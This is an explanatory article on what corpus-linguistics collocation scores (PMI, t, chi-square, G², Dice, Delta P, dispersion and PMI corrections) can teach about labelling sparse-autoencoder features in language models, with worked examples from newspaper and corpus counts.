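# What collocation statistics from corpus linguistics can teach feature interpretation

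## What are features and collocations, and why compare them?

Feature interpretation is AI research that tries to work out what the internal parts of a language model respond to and what they do. A feature is a direction or unit inside the model, such as a single neuron. Researchers try to give each feature a short label in plain English, such as "birdwatching". Their evidence is the passages of text that activate the feature and a list of the words whose scores it raises or lowers when the model predicts the next word.

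Collocation is the tendency of certain words to appear together more often than chance predicts. Corpus linguists, who study language by counting things in large collections of text, use it to learn about a word's meaning from the words that often appear near it. Over several decades they have developed a range of scores for measuring collocation, and they know a lot about how each one goes wrong. A common fault is that very rare words rank highest.

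Someone who labels a feature from its top words works much like a dictionary-maker with a list of a word's neighbours, and may make the same mistakes. How similar the two tasks are depends on how a language model produces its scores.

### Tokens, states and logits

Software first cuts a text into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is usually one token, including the space before it, while a rarer word is split into several. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that interpretability researchers still use, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. For each token in the text, the model keeps a list of numbers, 768 of them in GPT-2 small, and each layer in turn adds to that list. Researchers usually call this running total the residual stream, but "internal state" is plainer.

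After the last layer, the model turns the state into a prediction of the next token. It uses the unembedding matrix, a table of weights with one row for each token in the vocabulary. The model multiplies the state by a token's row, number by number, and adds up the products to get that token's logit. Softmax then raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total, which gives probabilities that add up to one.

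A made-up case with a two-number state and a three-token vocabulary is small enough to work by hand. Let the state be (2, 1), and then let some feature add (0, 1) to it, so that it becomes (2, 2). (Real models also rescale the state just before this step.)

| Token | Row of the unembedding matrix | Logit before | Logit after | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| war | (1, 2) | 4 | 6 | 38% | 73% |
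| deal | (2, 0.5) | 4.5 | 5 | 62% | 27% |
| tea | (−1, 1) | −1 | 0 | 0.25% | 0.18% |

The feature's logit effect is the change in each token's logit: 2 for "war", 1 for "tea" and 0.5 for "deal". A list that ranks tokens by this effect puts "tea" second, even though "tea" was very unlikely before the feature acted and becomes even less likely afterwards, because the logit of "war" rises so much more. The list omits each token's initial probability, which a corpus linguist would ask about immediately.

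### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

Many neurons, the individual units inside a model's layers, seem impossible to label, although they are the obvious candidates. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They propose that this happens because of superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. If they are right, researchers need to find and then label directions, which are particular mixtures of neurons.

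A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that researchers train for this purpose. It takes a vector **x** of the model's internal activations, which can be the state itself or the outputs of one layer's neurons, and works in two steps. The encoder computes a value for every feature *i*:

f_i(**x**) = ReLU(W_e(**x** − **b**_d) + **b**_e)_i

In words: subtract a fixed offset from the activations, take a weighted sum using the weights that belong to feature *i*, add a constant, and replace the result with zero if it is negative. The decoder then rebuilds the original vector from the features that are left:

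**x** ≈ **b** + Σ f_i(**x**) **d**_i

Here **b** is again a fixed offset, and **d**_i is the direction of feature *i*, a column of the decoder's weight matrix. If only features 12 and 907 are active, with values 3 and 0.5, the SAE's version of **x** is the offset plus three times direction 12 plus half of direction 907.

Training pushes the rebuilt vector towards the original and penalises large feature values, so that most stay at zero. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) explains that if only a few features are active at once, each is more likely to match one specific concept. The penalty encourages this but doesn't guarantee it. Bricken and colleagues trained their SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features, and looked most closely at one with 4,096.

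The encoder's weights determine when a feature is active, and the decoder's direction determines what the feature adds to the state. The training objective does not include next-token prediction, so training does not force a feature's effect on the output to be consistent with a label based on its inputs. Bricken and colleagues want the two to be consistent, but they treat this lack of a constraint as an advantage because the effect can then be used to check the label.

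### One feature seen from both sides

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that responds to one topic and promotes words from another. It is active mainly on sentences about competition in finance and business, but it makes words about war more likely.

The two halves of that description come from separate procedures. To get activating examples, researchers run a large body of text through the model, record the feature's value at every token and keep mostly the passages where the value is highest. To get the words, Gur-Arieh and colleagues multiply the feature's direction by the unembedding matrix and take the fifty highest-scoring and fifty lowest-scoring tokens, which requires no text. A second language model, called the explainer model, then turns the passages or the tokens into a one-sentence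 label.

From the passages alone, a sensible label for this feature would be "business competition". From the tokens alone, it would be "war", and readers might then expect the feature to be active on accounts of battles. Gur-Arieh and colleagues use both and describe the feature as promoting the concept of war in social and business settings, as in "trade war", "bidding war" and "culture war". Neither short label is exactly false, but each describes only one side of the feature and can lead readers to guess wrongly about the other.

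Most token lists are messier than this. Neuronpedia, a public website with pages for many features, shows a feature from GPT-2 small whose positive list begins with "liness" (0.95) and "clean". These look like fragments of "cleanliness". The negative list begins with "yip" (−0.96), "sson", "uld" and "ional", and has no obvious theme, though the effect on "yip" is about as large as the effect on "liness". The feature may suppress "yip" for a reason, or "yip" may be like "tea" in the toy example, a token the model would almost never have written anyway.

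The same question arises for single neurons, which researchers returned to in the autumn of 2026. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October), Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in one large model have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November), Shone and Dunlap interpret neurons by what they add to the output as well as by what activates them. Their first example is a neuron that adds "John" to the output for two unrelated prompts, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and one about who wrote the last of the four Gospels. The automatic description of when that neuron activates does not mention John.

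### The company a word keeps

Linguists were collecting collocations before anyone scored them by computer. Harold Palmer published a report on them in 1933. In 1957, the British linguist J. R. Firth wrote the widely quoted line "You shall know a word by the company it keeps" (quoted in Stubbs, 2007). Firth thought context was part of meaning, and the surrounding words are the part of context that a linguist can count.

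The linguist M. A. K. Halliday gave the standard example in 1966. English speakers say "strong tea" rather than "powerful tea", although the second phrase is grammatical and easy to understand. Manning and Schütze (1999), in *Foundations of Statistical Natural Language Processing*, looked for both phrases in four months of *New York Times* text, about 14 million words, and found neither. When they searched the web in March 1998, they got 799 hits for "strong tea" and 17 for "powerful tea". Most of the 17 were in papers by computational linguists about collocation, which shows that a corpus count depends on who wrote the texts.

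In the newspaper, the nouns that most often followed "strong" were "support" (50 times), "safety", "sales" and "opposition". Those that most often followed "powerful" were "force" (13 times), "computers", "position" and "men". A learner of English could get a fair idea of how the words differ from these lists alone. But "man" follows both adjectives, and we can't tell from counts alone what to make of that.

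A worse problem with plain counting is that it favors pairs of common words. The most frequent pair of adjacent words in the same corpus was "of the", with 80,871 occurrences, and of the twenty most frequent pairs, only "New York" interested Manning and Schütze. Even "new companies" may be frequent only because "new" and "companies" are. A useful score therefore has to compare how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance, given how common each word is (its base rate). Association scores differ largely in how they use these base rates.

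Manning and Schütze use "collocation" in a narrower sense, for conventional expressions whose meaning goes a little beyond the sum of their parts. In "strong tea", for example, "strong" means something like rich in an active ingredient. The comparison with features requires only the statistical sense. In that sense, the word under study is the node, and a collocate is any word that occurs near it more often than expected by chance. "Near" often means within three or four words on either side, so "knocked" and "door" can count as a pair even with "on his" between them.

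Linguists read concordances as well as lists. A concordance shows every occurrence of the node on its own line, with some text to the left and right, which gives lexicographers the many examples in context that they need. *Language-based Examples in the Statistics Classroom* (2014) prints such lines for "up", from the Brown Corpus of American English, sorted by the word before it so that repeated phrases appear together.

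### Matching the parts

| Studying a word in a corpus | Labelling a feature in a language model |
|---|---|
| Node: the word under study | Feature: the direction or unit under study |
| Concordance line: one occurrence of the node, with its context | Activating example: a passage in which the feature is active, with the token marked |
| Collocate list: words ranked by association with the node | Top-token list: tokens ranked by logit effect |
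| Corpus base rate: how often a word occurs overall | Baseline probability: how likely the model was to write a token without the feature's contribution |

The match is closest in a phrase like "trade war". If the feature is active on "trade" and raises the logit of "war", then its top token is also a collocate of the word that activated it. Firth might have found this comparison natural. According to Stubbs (2013), he often thought of collocation as psychological, a matter of what people expect to come next, and a model's output gives a probability for each possible next token.

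The table leaves out at least one large difference, though. A collocate list summarises the concordance, so every word on it occurs in some of the lines, and a linguist who distrusts the score can read them. A top-token list that comes from the model's weights doesn't summarise any passages, so "war" could head the list for a feature whose activating examples never contain the word. The token list is therefore separate evidence, which makes it more informative than a collocate list in one respect but also harder to check.

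The correspondence as a whole is partly a synthesis, not an established result, but several papers already make part of it. Two of them use inverse document frequency, a search-engine weighting that gives an item less weight the more documents it appears in. *Decoding Dense Embeddings* (2025) applies it to SAE features in a search system. On a passage about the cost of living in the 1960s, a vague feature labeled "Definitions and concept distinctions in text" dominated the ranking until the weighting brought up one about financial and social benchmarks around 1960. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) uses the same idea to match mathematical statements across formal proof languages. Without the weighting, SAE features did worse than the model's ordinary internal state in 15 of 18 comparisons. Both papers correct for features that are active too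 often, which is a different problem from rare tokens at the top of a feature's list, but they do so as a linguist would, by taking the base rate into account.

Other papers draw more directly on the collocation literature. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites two of its standard works on mutual information, by Church and Hanks and by Bouma. Wu and colleagues, in a 2025 paper cited by *SAGE* (2025), also base explanations of SAE features on mutual information. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly, without drawing on linguistics, that researchers should treat an explanation as a statistical estimate and test it against explicit alternatives. For a top-token list, one such alternative is that the tokens are there because they are rare. The paper's title refers to a brain-scanning study in which standard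 analyses found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon, and the paper reports that interpretability methods, including SAEs, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

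## How do corpus linguists score word association?

The common collocation scores all compare how often a pair of words occurs with how often it would occur by chance. They make this comparison in different ways, and the choice of score can reverse a ranking.

### From counts to a contingency table

Manning and Schütze use the pair "new companies" as an example, drawn from their *New York Times* corpus of 14,307,668 running words. "New" occurs 15,828 times, "companies" 4,675 times, and the phrase "new companies" 8 times. A contingency table counts every pair of adjacent words by whether the first is "new" and whether the second is "companies".

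| | Second word is "companies" | Second word is anything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First word is "new" | 8 | 15,820 | 15,828 |
| First word is anything else | 4,667 | 14,287,173 | 14,291,840 |
| Total | 4,675 | 14,302,993 | 14,307,668 |

(The book prints 14,287,181 in the largest cell, which is 8 too many for its own total. The scores below are the same either way.)

"New" makes up one word in every 904. If the word before "companies" were a random draw from the corpus, then "new" would fill that place in one case out of 904, or about 5.2 times in 4,675. In general, with R for the first word's total, C for the second word's total and N for the size of the corpus, the expected count is

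E = R × C / N

The observed count, O, is 8. Eight against 5.2 is nearly all the information that the simpler scores use.

Comparing how often a word pair occurs with how often chance predicts it is more informative than counting alone. In the Brown Corpus, "is to" occurs 260 times, slightly below the 267 predicted by chance (Evert, 2011, *Statistical Association and Multiword Expressions*). "Of the" occurs 9,702 times against an expected 2,187, so a pair can be more than four times as frequent as chance predicts and still be one that no dictionary-maker wants.

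The table also depends on what the linguist counts as "together". Evert ranks the collocates of "sell" in the British National Corpus (BNC) under several definitions of "together". Counting only the two words after "sell" gives the top collocates "share", "goods" and "product", which are things people sell. Counting the whole sentence, with the same scoring formula, gives "price", "company" and "market", which belong to the topic of selling.

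### How far above chance: PMI

Church and Hanks (1990), in *Word Association Norms, Mutual Information, and Lexicography*, proposed the score that linguists now call pointwise mutual information, or PMI. They took it from Robert Fano's 1961 work on information theory. It is the logarithm of observed over expected:

PMI = log₂(O / E)

For "new companies", 8 divided by 5.17 is 1.55, so the PMI is log₂(1.55), or about 0.63 bits. Each bit is a doubling, so a PMI of 0 means that the pair is as frequent as chance predicts, 1 means twice as frequent, and 10 means about a thousand times as frequent. PMI also equals the logarithm of P(second word | first word) / P(second word). At a random point in the corpus, the chance that the next word is "companies" is about 33 in 100,000. After "new", it is about 51 in 100,000, also 1.55 times as high.

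Church and Hanks applied the score to pairs beginning with "set" in 44 million words of Associated Press news from 1988. "Set up" scores 7.3, "set off" 6.2 and "set out" 4.4. "Set in" occurs more often than "set off" and "set out" together, but it scores only 1.8 because "in" is so common. "Set about" scores −0.6, slightly below chance. The top three are phrasal verbs that a dictionary would list, but so is "set about" (as in "set about repairing it"), so a low score doesn't show that a pair isn't a phrasal verb.

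Church and Hanks found, as "a very rough rule of thumb", that pairs scoring above 3 tended to be interesting. They also ignored pairs that occurred five times or fewer, because the score is unstable for small counts. Researchers still use similar cut-offs, which Gries and Durrant (2020) describe in *Analyzing Co-occurrence Data* as practical stopgaps with little theory behind them. Church and Hanks counted the second word anywhere in a five-word window, so it could appear in four positions instead of one. They note that correcting for this would subtract 2 from every score. Their threshold of 3 is therefore 1 on the corrected scale, or twice the chance rate, while a PMI of 3 for adjacent words means eight times the chance rate.

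### How sure the counts make us: t, chi-square and G²

The counts are so small that 8 occurrences against 5.172 expected could easily be luck. PMI would be the same for 8,000 occurrences against 5,172 expected, though luck could hardly explain that surplus.

The t score divides the surplus by roughly the amount that such a count varies by chance, which is the square root of the count:

t = (O − E) / √O

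For "new companies", the surplus is 2.83 and √8 is also 2.83, so t is about 1.0. The surplus is no bigger than ordinary random variation. Manning and Schütze require a t above 2.576 before they reject chance, and the t for "new companies" is far below that.

Pearson's chi-square uses all four cells of the table. For each cell, take the difference between observed and expected, square it, divide by the expected count, and add up the results:

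χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

The chi-square total is about 1.55, nearly all of it from the "new companies" cell. A pair needs 3.84 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so "new companies" is not significant on this test or the t test. Manning and Schütze accept this result because the phrase means no more than its two words do.

Both tests rely on approximations that need reasonably large expected counts, which most word pairs don't have. Dunning (1993), in *Accurate Methods for the Statistics of Surprise and Coincidence*, examined 2,693 word pairs in a sample of about 32,000 words from a Swiss bank. He found that chi-square was valid for only 11 of them, all of which contained the word "the".

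Dunning's replacement is the log-likelihood ratio, G², which compares two explanations of the same counts. In the first, "companies" has one probability, 33 in 100,000, whatever word comes before it. In the second, it has one probability after "new" (51 in 100,000) and a separate one after all other words. For each explanation, calculate how probable the actual counts are, using the formula for repeated coin tosses with a biased coin. G² is twice the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two results, and it simplifies to a sum over the four cells:

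G² = 2 Σ O ln(O / E)

"New companies" scores about 1.3. Undoing the logarithm shows that the counts are about twice as probable under the second explanation as under the first. That is weak support, because the second explanation has an extra number to adjust and so can never fit worse than the first.

G² and chi-square also become large when two words occur together less often than expected by chance, so a linguist has to check separately that the observed count is above the expected one.

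### Why nearly every pair is significant

Manning and Schütze ran the t test on the 831 word pairs that occur exactly 20 times in their corpus. For 824 of them, the test rejected the hypothesis that the words occur together only by chance. At the strict significance level they used, chance alone would produce about four rejections. Yet they would count only a fraction of the 824 pairs as collocations.

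The test is working correctly here, but the assumption it rejects, that neighbouring words are independent, was never plausible. Grammar, topic and habit all make some words more likely than others after a given word, so almost any pair that occurs 20 times will depart from independence by some amount. Dunning acknowledges this and uses the statistic only to bring strongly associated pairs to the top of a list.

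A larger corpus makes this problem worse. If every count in the *New York Times* corpus were ten times as high, "new companies" would occur 80 times against an expected 52. Its PMI would still be 0.63, but t would rise to 3.2 and G² to 13. Both would pass the strict threshold, even though the phrase would be no more of a collocation than before. For this reason, linguists mostly use the scores to rank pairs and pay little attention to the significance level.

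PMI and t rank word pairs in the same order when every pair has the same count. Manning and Schütze list ten pairs with 20 occurrences each, and both scores rank them from "Ayatollah Ruhollah" at the top to "time last" at the bottom. With O fixed at 20, both scores depend only on the expected count and fall as it rises, so the two rankings can differ only when the pairs have different counts.

### "Most powerful" against "powerful cudgels"

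In the same corpus, "powerful" occurs 932 times. "Most" occurs 12,593 times, 150 of them before "powerful". "Cudgels" occurs only three times, two of them after "powerful".

| | new companies | most powerful | powerful cudgels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed count | 8 | 150 | 2 |
| Expected count | 5.2 | 0.82 | 0.0002 |
| PMI | 0.63 | 7.5 | 13.3 |
| t | 1.0 | 12.2 | 1.4 |
| G² | 1.3 | 1,291 | 34 |

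PMI puts "powerful cudgels" far ahead. Two occurrences are about 10,000 times the expected number, while 150 occurrences of "most powerful" are about 183 times theirs. G² reverses the order. PMI is a score of strength: it measures how far the pair is above chance. G² and t are scores of evidence, and they measure how hard it would be to explain the counts by chance. Two sightings of a rare word can give an enormous ratio, but they can't give much evidence. (This is where PMI's preference for rare words comes from.)

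"Powerful computers" shows the distinction more clearly. It occurs 10 times and has a PMI of 7.4, almost the same as "most powerful", but its G² is 83, compared with 1,291. The two associations are about equally strong, and the G² scores differ because "most powerful" occurs far more often in the corpus.

Gries and Durrant object that scores like G² mix up frequency and strength, so a reader can't tell from a high value alone whether it comes from a moderately strong association between very common words or a very strong one between less common words. This mixing also makes G² values from corpora of different sizes hard to compare. For such comparisons they want a score that reflects strength alone, such as the odds ratio, which is the product of the two cells on one diagonal of the table divided by the product of the other two.

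The scores that measure evidence don't always agree, either. A pair seen twice can never have a t above √2 (1.41), so "powerful cudgels" would fail the t test however rare its words were, but its G² of 34 is well over the threshold of 7.88 for the same significance level. Manning and Schütze add in a footnote that the significance thresholds for G² also become unreliable when an expected count is below 1, as it is for both "powerful" pairs in the table. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than any probability a linguist might derive from the scores.

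Scores of strength can disagree as well, because "strength" has more than one meaning. The Dice coefficient measures how large a share of the two words' occurrences they spend together:

Dice = 2O / (R + C)

The Dice coefficient runs from 0 to 1 and reaches 1 only if neither word ever occurs without the other. "Most powerful" scores 0.022 and "powerful cudgels" 0.004, the opposite order from PMI. "Powerful cudgels" scores lower on Dice because 930 of the 932 occurrences of "powerful" are without "cudgels", and each of them reduces the pair's score.

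A lexicographer might reasonably want neither "most powerful" nor "powerful cudgels". "Most" goes in front of nearly any long adjective, and the two mentions of cudgels could come from a single columnist. Manning and Schütze's G² list for "powerful" has better phrases further down, including "powerful computers", "powerful force" and "powerful symbol".

Which score best matches what people know about words seems to depend on whether they are learners or native speakers. Gries and Durrant summarise a 2014 study in which Durrant re-analysed 19 tests of how well learners of English knew its collocations. Plain frequency and t predicted the learners' results much better than PMI did, with correlations of about 0.24 to 0.27 in the better of two corpora. An earlier study of reading speed and accuracy by Ellis and colleagues found a similar pattern in learners, but in native speakers PMI was the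 useful predictor and frequency was not. The correlations for learners are modest, but these results suggest that no score is best for every purpose.

Lexicographers also use t to compare two nodes. The score is then the difference between the two counts, divided by the square root of their sum. The plain counts left it unclear what to make of "man", which follows "strong" 9 times and "powerful" 7 times. Its score is 2 divided by 4, or 0.5, so the counts give no reason to think that it is associated more with one adjective than the other. "Support", with 50 occurrences after "strong" and none after "powerful", gets 7.1, and "computers", with 10 after "powerful" and none after "strong", gets 3.2. Church and Hanks used lists like these to argue that "strong" describes an inner quality and "powerful" an effect on the outside world. For example, a group's strong support is committed whether or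 not the group can change anything, while a powerful supporter is able to change things.

### Which word predicts which

PMI, G², Dice and the t score each give a word pair one score, whichever word the linguist starts from. Gries (2013), in *50-something years of work on collocations*, argues that this hides differences in how well each word predicts the other. The word after "according" is almost certainly "to", but nobody who saw only "to" could guess that "according" came before it.

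Gries recommends a score from the psychology of learning, Delta P. It takes the probability of one word when the other is present and subtracts its probability when the other is absent:

ΔP(second | first) = P(second | first) − P(second | any other first word)

Swapping the two words gives ΔP(first | second), which is usually different. For "powerful cudgels", ΔP from "cudgels" back to "powerful" is 0.67, because two of the three occurrences of "cudgels" follow "powerful". ΔP from "powerful" forward to "cudgels" is only 0.002. PMI is 13.3 in both directions. The gap is smaller for "most powerful", where ΔP is 0.16 from "powerful" back to "most" and 0.012 from "most" forward to "powerful".

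Lopsided pairs are common, at least among fixed phrases. Gries calculated both values for 262 two-word units in the spoken part of the BNC, and the values differed by 0.5 or more for 68 of them. In a random sample of 237 adjacent pairs, only 8 had a difference that large, and most of those were stock expressions such as "sort of" and "I mean".

His neatest example is a pair of Latin phrases:

| | G² | ΔP, first word to second | ΔP, second word to first |
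|---|---|---|---|
| de facto | 58.2 | 0.01 | 0.75 |
| ipso facto | 29.8 | 1 | 0.25 |

G² marks both phrases as strongly associated. Delta P also shows that "ipso" is always followed by "facto", while "de" hardly predicts it. But a Delta P can rest on very little data. These values fit a corpus in which "facto" occurs four times, three times after "de" and once after "ipso", so the perfect score of 1 would come from a single occurrence. Like PMI, Delta P measures the strength of an association, and Gries himself suggests weighting it by frequency.

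PMI divides by the base rate, while Delta P subtracts something very close to it. For most words the base rate is tiny, so subtracting it changes little, and Delta P ends up close to the plain conditional probability. Gries and Durrant calculate both values for the verb "regard" and the construction in "regarded as the greatest threat". "Regard" appears in that construction in 80 of its 99 uses, a conditional probability of 0.808, and Delta P is 0.804. In the other direction, from the construction to the verb, both values are about 0.116. Dividing by a tiny base rate has a much larger effect, which is why "powerful cudgels" has a PMI of 13.3.

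Some evidence suggests that direction matters to speakers. Gries re-analysed an experiment in which people read the start of a sentence, up to and including the verb, and completed it however they liked. Delta P from the verb to the construction helped predict what they wrote. But the task has an obvious direction, and a symmetric score had already done well on the same data.

Church and Hanks found "doctors" shortly before "nurses" 99 times and after it only 10 times. These counts show which word people usually put first, but they don't measure how well either word predicts the other.

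### Dispersion: where the occurrences fall

A contingency table adds up counts from the whole corpus, so it can't distinguish a phrase that many writers use from one that a single writer repeats. If all eight cases of "new companies" came from one article about start-ups, every score described so far would be the same.

Dispersion is how evenly the occurrences spread over the parts of a corpus, which are usually its texts. The simplest measure is the share of parts that contain the item at all. Gries (2008), in *Dispersions and adjusted frequencies in corpora*, introduced a finer one, the deviation of proportions:

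DP = ½ Σ |vᵢ − sᵢ|

Here sᵢ is part *i*'s share of all the words in the corpus, and vᵢ is its share of the item's occurrences. The sum runs over all the parts.

In an invented corpus with four equal parts, each sᵢ is 0.25. If a phrase occurs eight times, twice in each part, every vᵢ is also 0.25 and DP is 0. If all eight occurrences are in the first part, the differences are 0.75, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.25. They add up to 1.5, and DP is half of that, 0.75, which is the highest value possible with four equal parts. If two parts have four occurrences each, DP is 0.5.

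In this original version, a low DP means an even spread. Other linguists reverse the scale. *Bootstrapping dispersion measures* (2025), for instance, uses a modified DP on which 1 is the most even, and applies it to the word "thirteen" in a corpus of recorded conversation. It divides the corpus by speaker, giving 668 parts, which makes sense for speech because a few people might account for most of the uses.

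Gries (2013) wants linguists to weight every association score by dispersion. He reports that frequencies adjusted this way sometimes match people's reaction times better than plain frequencies do. Durrant's study of learners gives the idea only faint support, because learners knew widely dispersed collocations only slightly better, and the relationship was significant in just one of the two corpora he used.

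A pair of words can have a high association score and good dispersion even when one of the words has a stronger partner. In an invented example, Gries has one word occur with a second word 77 times, against about 3 expected, at similar rates in all three parts of a corpus. The pair's PMI is 4.7. But in the first part, the word occurs 30 times with that partner and 60 times with a third word, which appears only once elsewhere in that part. The pair's two-by-two table counts those 60 cases only as "anything else". Gries takes this as a reason to look inside the cells of the table and to treat the parts of the corpus separately. A simpler check would also have found the third word in this example, because scoring all of the first word's neighbours over the whole corpus gives it a PMI of 6.8.

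## Why do rare words reach the top of association lists?

PMI ranks the rare phrase "powerful cudgels" far above the common "most powerful". Rankings like this have two causes. First, PMI has a maximum value that is lower for common words and doesn't change as the corpus grows. Second, there is sampling noise, because which words occur together in a particular corpus is partly chance. Methods that correct one of these problems often don't correct the other.

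### The ceiling

Suppose that two words occur only together, *f* times each. The observed count is f and the expected count is f × f / N, so

PMI = log₂(N / f)

In the *New York Times* corpus of 14.3 million words, two words that occur only together have a PMI of 23.8 bits if the pair occurs once, 19.4 if it occurs 20 times and 10.5 if it occurs 10,000 times, even though each word predicts the other perfectly in all three cases. Manning and Schütze conclude that PMI is a bad measure of dependence but a good measure of independence, because unrelated words score about 0 however common they are.

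PMI also has a maximum for pairs whose words don't always occur together. A pair can't occur more often than the rarer of its two words, so its PMI can't exceed log₂(N / M), where M is the count of the more common word. "Most" occurs 12,593 times, so no pair that includes it can score above 10.1. Even if every "powerful" in the newspaper came right after "most", "most powerful" would rank below "powerful cudgels", which scores 13.3.

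In a list of collocates for a single node, all words rarer than the node have the same maximum score, which is 13.9 for "powerful". But rare words reach it much more easily. A word that occurs once in the corpus scores 13.9 if that occurrence comes right after "powerful", while a word that occurs 900 times reaches that score only if all 900 occurrences do.

Manning and Schütze also give an example with counts in the thousands, too large for noise to explain the result. It uses debates of the Canadian parliament, with each French sentence matched to its English translation. "House" appears in the English for 87% of the French sentences with "chambre" and 92% of those with "communes", because "House of Commons" is "Chambre des communes". PMI is therefore slightly higher for "communes" (4.2 against 4.1), although "chambre" is the correct translation. Both scores are close to the maximum for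 "house", about 4.35. PMI leaves out how often each French word appears when the English has "house", which is 73% of the time for "chambre" and only 11% for "communes". Chi-square, which uses the whole table of counts, is 553,610 for "chambre" and 88,405 for "communes".

### Chance meetings

An invented corpus shows how noise gets to the top of a list. It has 14.3 million words in random order, so no word has any real association with another, and 10,000 distinct words occur exactly five times each. Any two of these have an expected count of only about 0.0000017 as neighbors, but there are 100 million ordered pairs, so about 175 will appear side by side by chance. Each has a PMI of 19.1, higher than "Ayatollah Ruhollah" in the real newspaper (18.4). The list leaves out the millions of pairs that never appear, so sorting by PMI puts these chance pairs at the top.

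Manning and Schütze show the same thing on real text. They scored ten word pairs that each occur exactly once in the first 1,000 documents of their corpus (roughly 630,000 words, judging by the scores), then rescored them on all 23,000 documents. Six of the ten pairs are below.

| Pair | PMI in 1,000 documents | PMI in 23,000 documents | Occurrences in 23,000 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwartz eschews | 16.95 | 14.46 | 1 |
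| fewest visits | 15.02 | 11.25 | 1 |
| Reds survived | 9.82 | 4.76 | 1 |
| marijuana growing | 9.21 | 8.04 | 6 |
| new converts | 6.68 | 5.73 | 3 |
| like offensive | 6.00 | 0.41 | 1 |

All ten scores fell in the new corpus, which is more than twenty times as large. Six of the pairs never occurred again, and Manning and Schütze consider none of those six a collocation, but four of them still top the new ranking. The pairs that did recur lost between one and two bits, so their first scores had overstated the ratio of observed to expected frequency by a factor of roughly two to four. Selection inflated the first scores, because a pair gets onto the list only if it occurs, and a pair that occurs once in a small sample has usually occurred more often than its underlying frequency would predict.

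The larger corpus improved the order a little, with "Marijuana growing" moving up and "Reds survived" moving down. But a larger corpus also adds new rare words, each with its own accidental neighbours, so collecting more text fixes the problem only slowly.

### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is a frequency threshold, such as Church and Hanks's rule of ignoring pairs that occur five times or fewer. This removes one-off accidents, but two words that occur only together, six times each, still score 21.2, so the pairs just above the threshold move to the top of the list. Manning and Schütze say a similar cut-off "only ameliorates" the problem.

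Other remedies change the score itself. The table shows the results for two invented pairs of words that occur only together and for the two real phrases. R is the count of the node ("powerful" in the last two columns), and m is the count of the rarer word.

| Score | Formula | Only together, once | Only together, 10,000 times | powerful cudgels | most powerful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMI | log₂(O / E) | 23.8 | 10.5 | 13.3 | 7.5 |
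| PMI² | log₂(O² / E) | 23.8 | 23.8 | 14.3 | 14.7 |
| PMI³ | log₂(O³ / E) | 23.8 | 37.1 | 15.3 | 22.0 |
| Normalised PMI | PMI / log₂(N / O) | 1 | 1 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| Discounted PMI | PMI × O/(O + 1) × m/(m + 1) | 5.9 | 10.5 | 6.7 | 7.5 |
| Smoothed PMI | log₂((O + ½) / (E + ½)) | 1.6 | 10.4 | 2.3 | 6.8 |
| Significance-based PMI | log₂(O / (E + 1.22√R)) | −0.3 | 6.3 | −4.2 | 2.0 |
| G² | 2 Σ O ln(O / E) | 35 | 165,000 | 34 | 1,291 |

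In 1994, Béatrice Daille proposed raising the observed count O in PMI to a higher power. Each extra power adds log₂ O to the score, which is zero for a pair that occurs once and 13.3 bits for a pair that occurs 10,000 times. Some versions use probabilities instead of counts, which shifts every score by the same amount. With PMI², the highest possible score is the same for rare and frequent pairs, and with PMI³ it rises with frequency.

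A drawback of PMI³ is that a score of zero no longer means a sequence occurs as often as chance predicts. "Is to" occurs slightly less often than expected in the Brown Corpus, but its PMI³ is 16.0. Bestgen (2021), in *Using Fisher's Exact Test to Evaluate Association Measures for N-grams*, therefore used ordinary PMI for every sequence that occurs less often than chance predicts.

Raising the joint probability in PMI to a power also changes what kind of word a list contains. Role and Nadif (2011) looked for the words most strongly associated with "football" in English Wikipedia. PMI gave "midfielder", "cornerbacks" and "goalkeepers", while PMI³ gave "league", "clubs" and "England". They count this as a success for PMI³, and its words are more familiar. But someone who had to guess "football" from one of these lists would probably do better with the PMI list.

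Gerlof Bouma's normalised PMI (2009) divides a pair's PMI by the highest PMI that a pair with the same count could have. Words that occur only together score 1 at any frequency, independent words score 0, and words that never occur together score −1. The scale is easy to read, but it doesn't correct for noise. Two words that each occur once, side by side, score 1, and "powerful cudgels" still ranks above "most powerful".

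Discounting lowers a score when it rests on few occurrences. Recchia and Nulty, in *Improving a Fundamental Measure of Lexical Association*, down-weight co-occurrences that involve low-frequency words. The factor in the table, a common choice, takes three-quarters off the score of a pair that occurs once and hardly changes the scores of frequent pairs, which is enough to put "most powerful" ahead. It is hard to justify choosing O/(O + 1) over a harsher or milder factor except by results.

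Smoothing adds a small constant to the observed and expected counts, which pulls their ratio towards 1 when there is little data. This effectively lowers the scores of chance pairings, but it lowers the scores of real associations between rare words just as much. With ½ added to both counts, the score for "Ayatollah Ruhollah" falls from 18.4 to 5.4, below "most powerful". The expected count for words this rare is practically zero, so the smoothed score becomes log₂(2O + 1), which depends only on the observed count, O.

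Damani (2013), in *Improving Pointwise Mutual Information (PMI) by Incorporating Significant Co-occurrence*, replaces the expected count with the highest count that chance would plausibly produce. The calculation uses Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on random variation. If the node occurs R times, the probability that chance alone lifts the count to E + R × t or more is at most exp(−2Rt²). Setting this limit equal to a small probability δ and solving for t gives

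score = log(O / (E + √R × √(ln δ / −2)))

The table uses δ = 0.05, which makes the last square root 1.22. Unlike PMI, this score rises when every count in the corpus grows by the same factor, because the allowance for chance grows more slowly than the counts.

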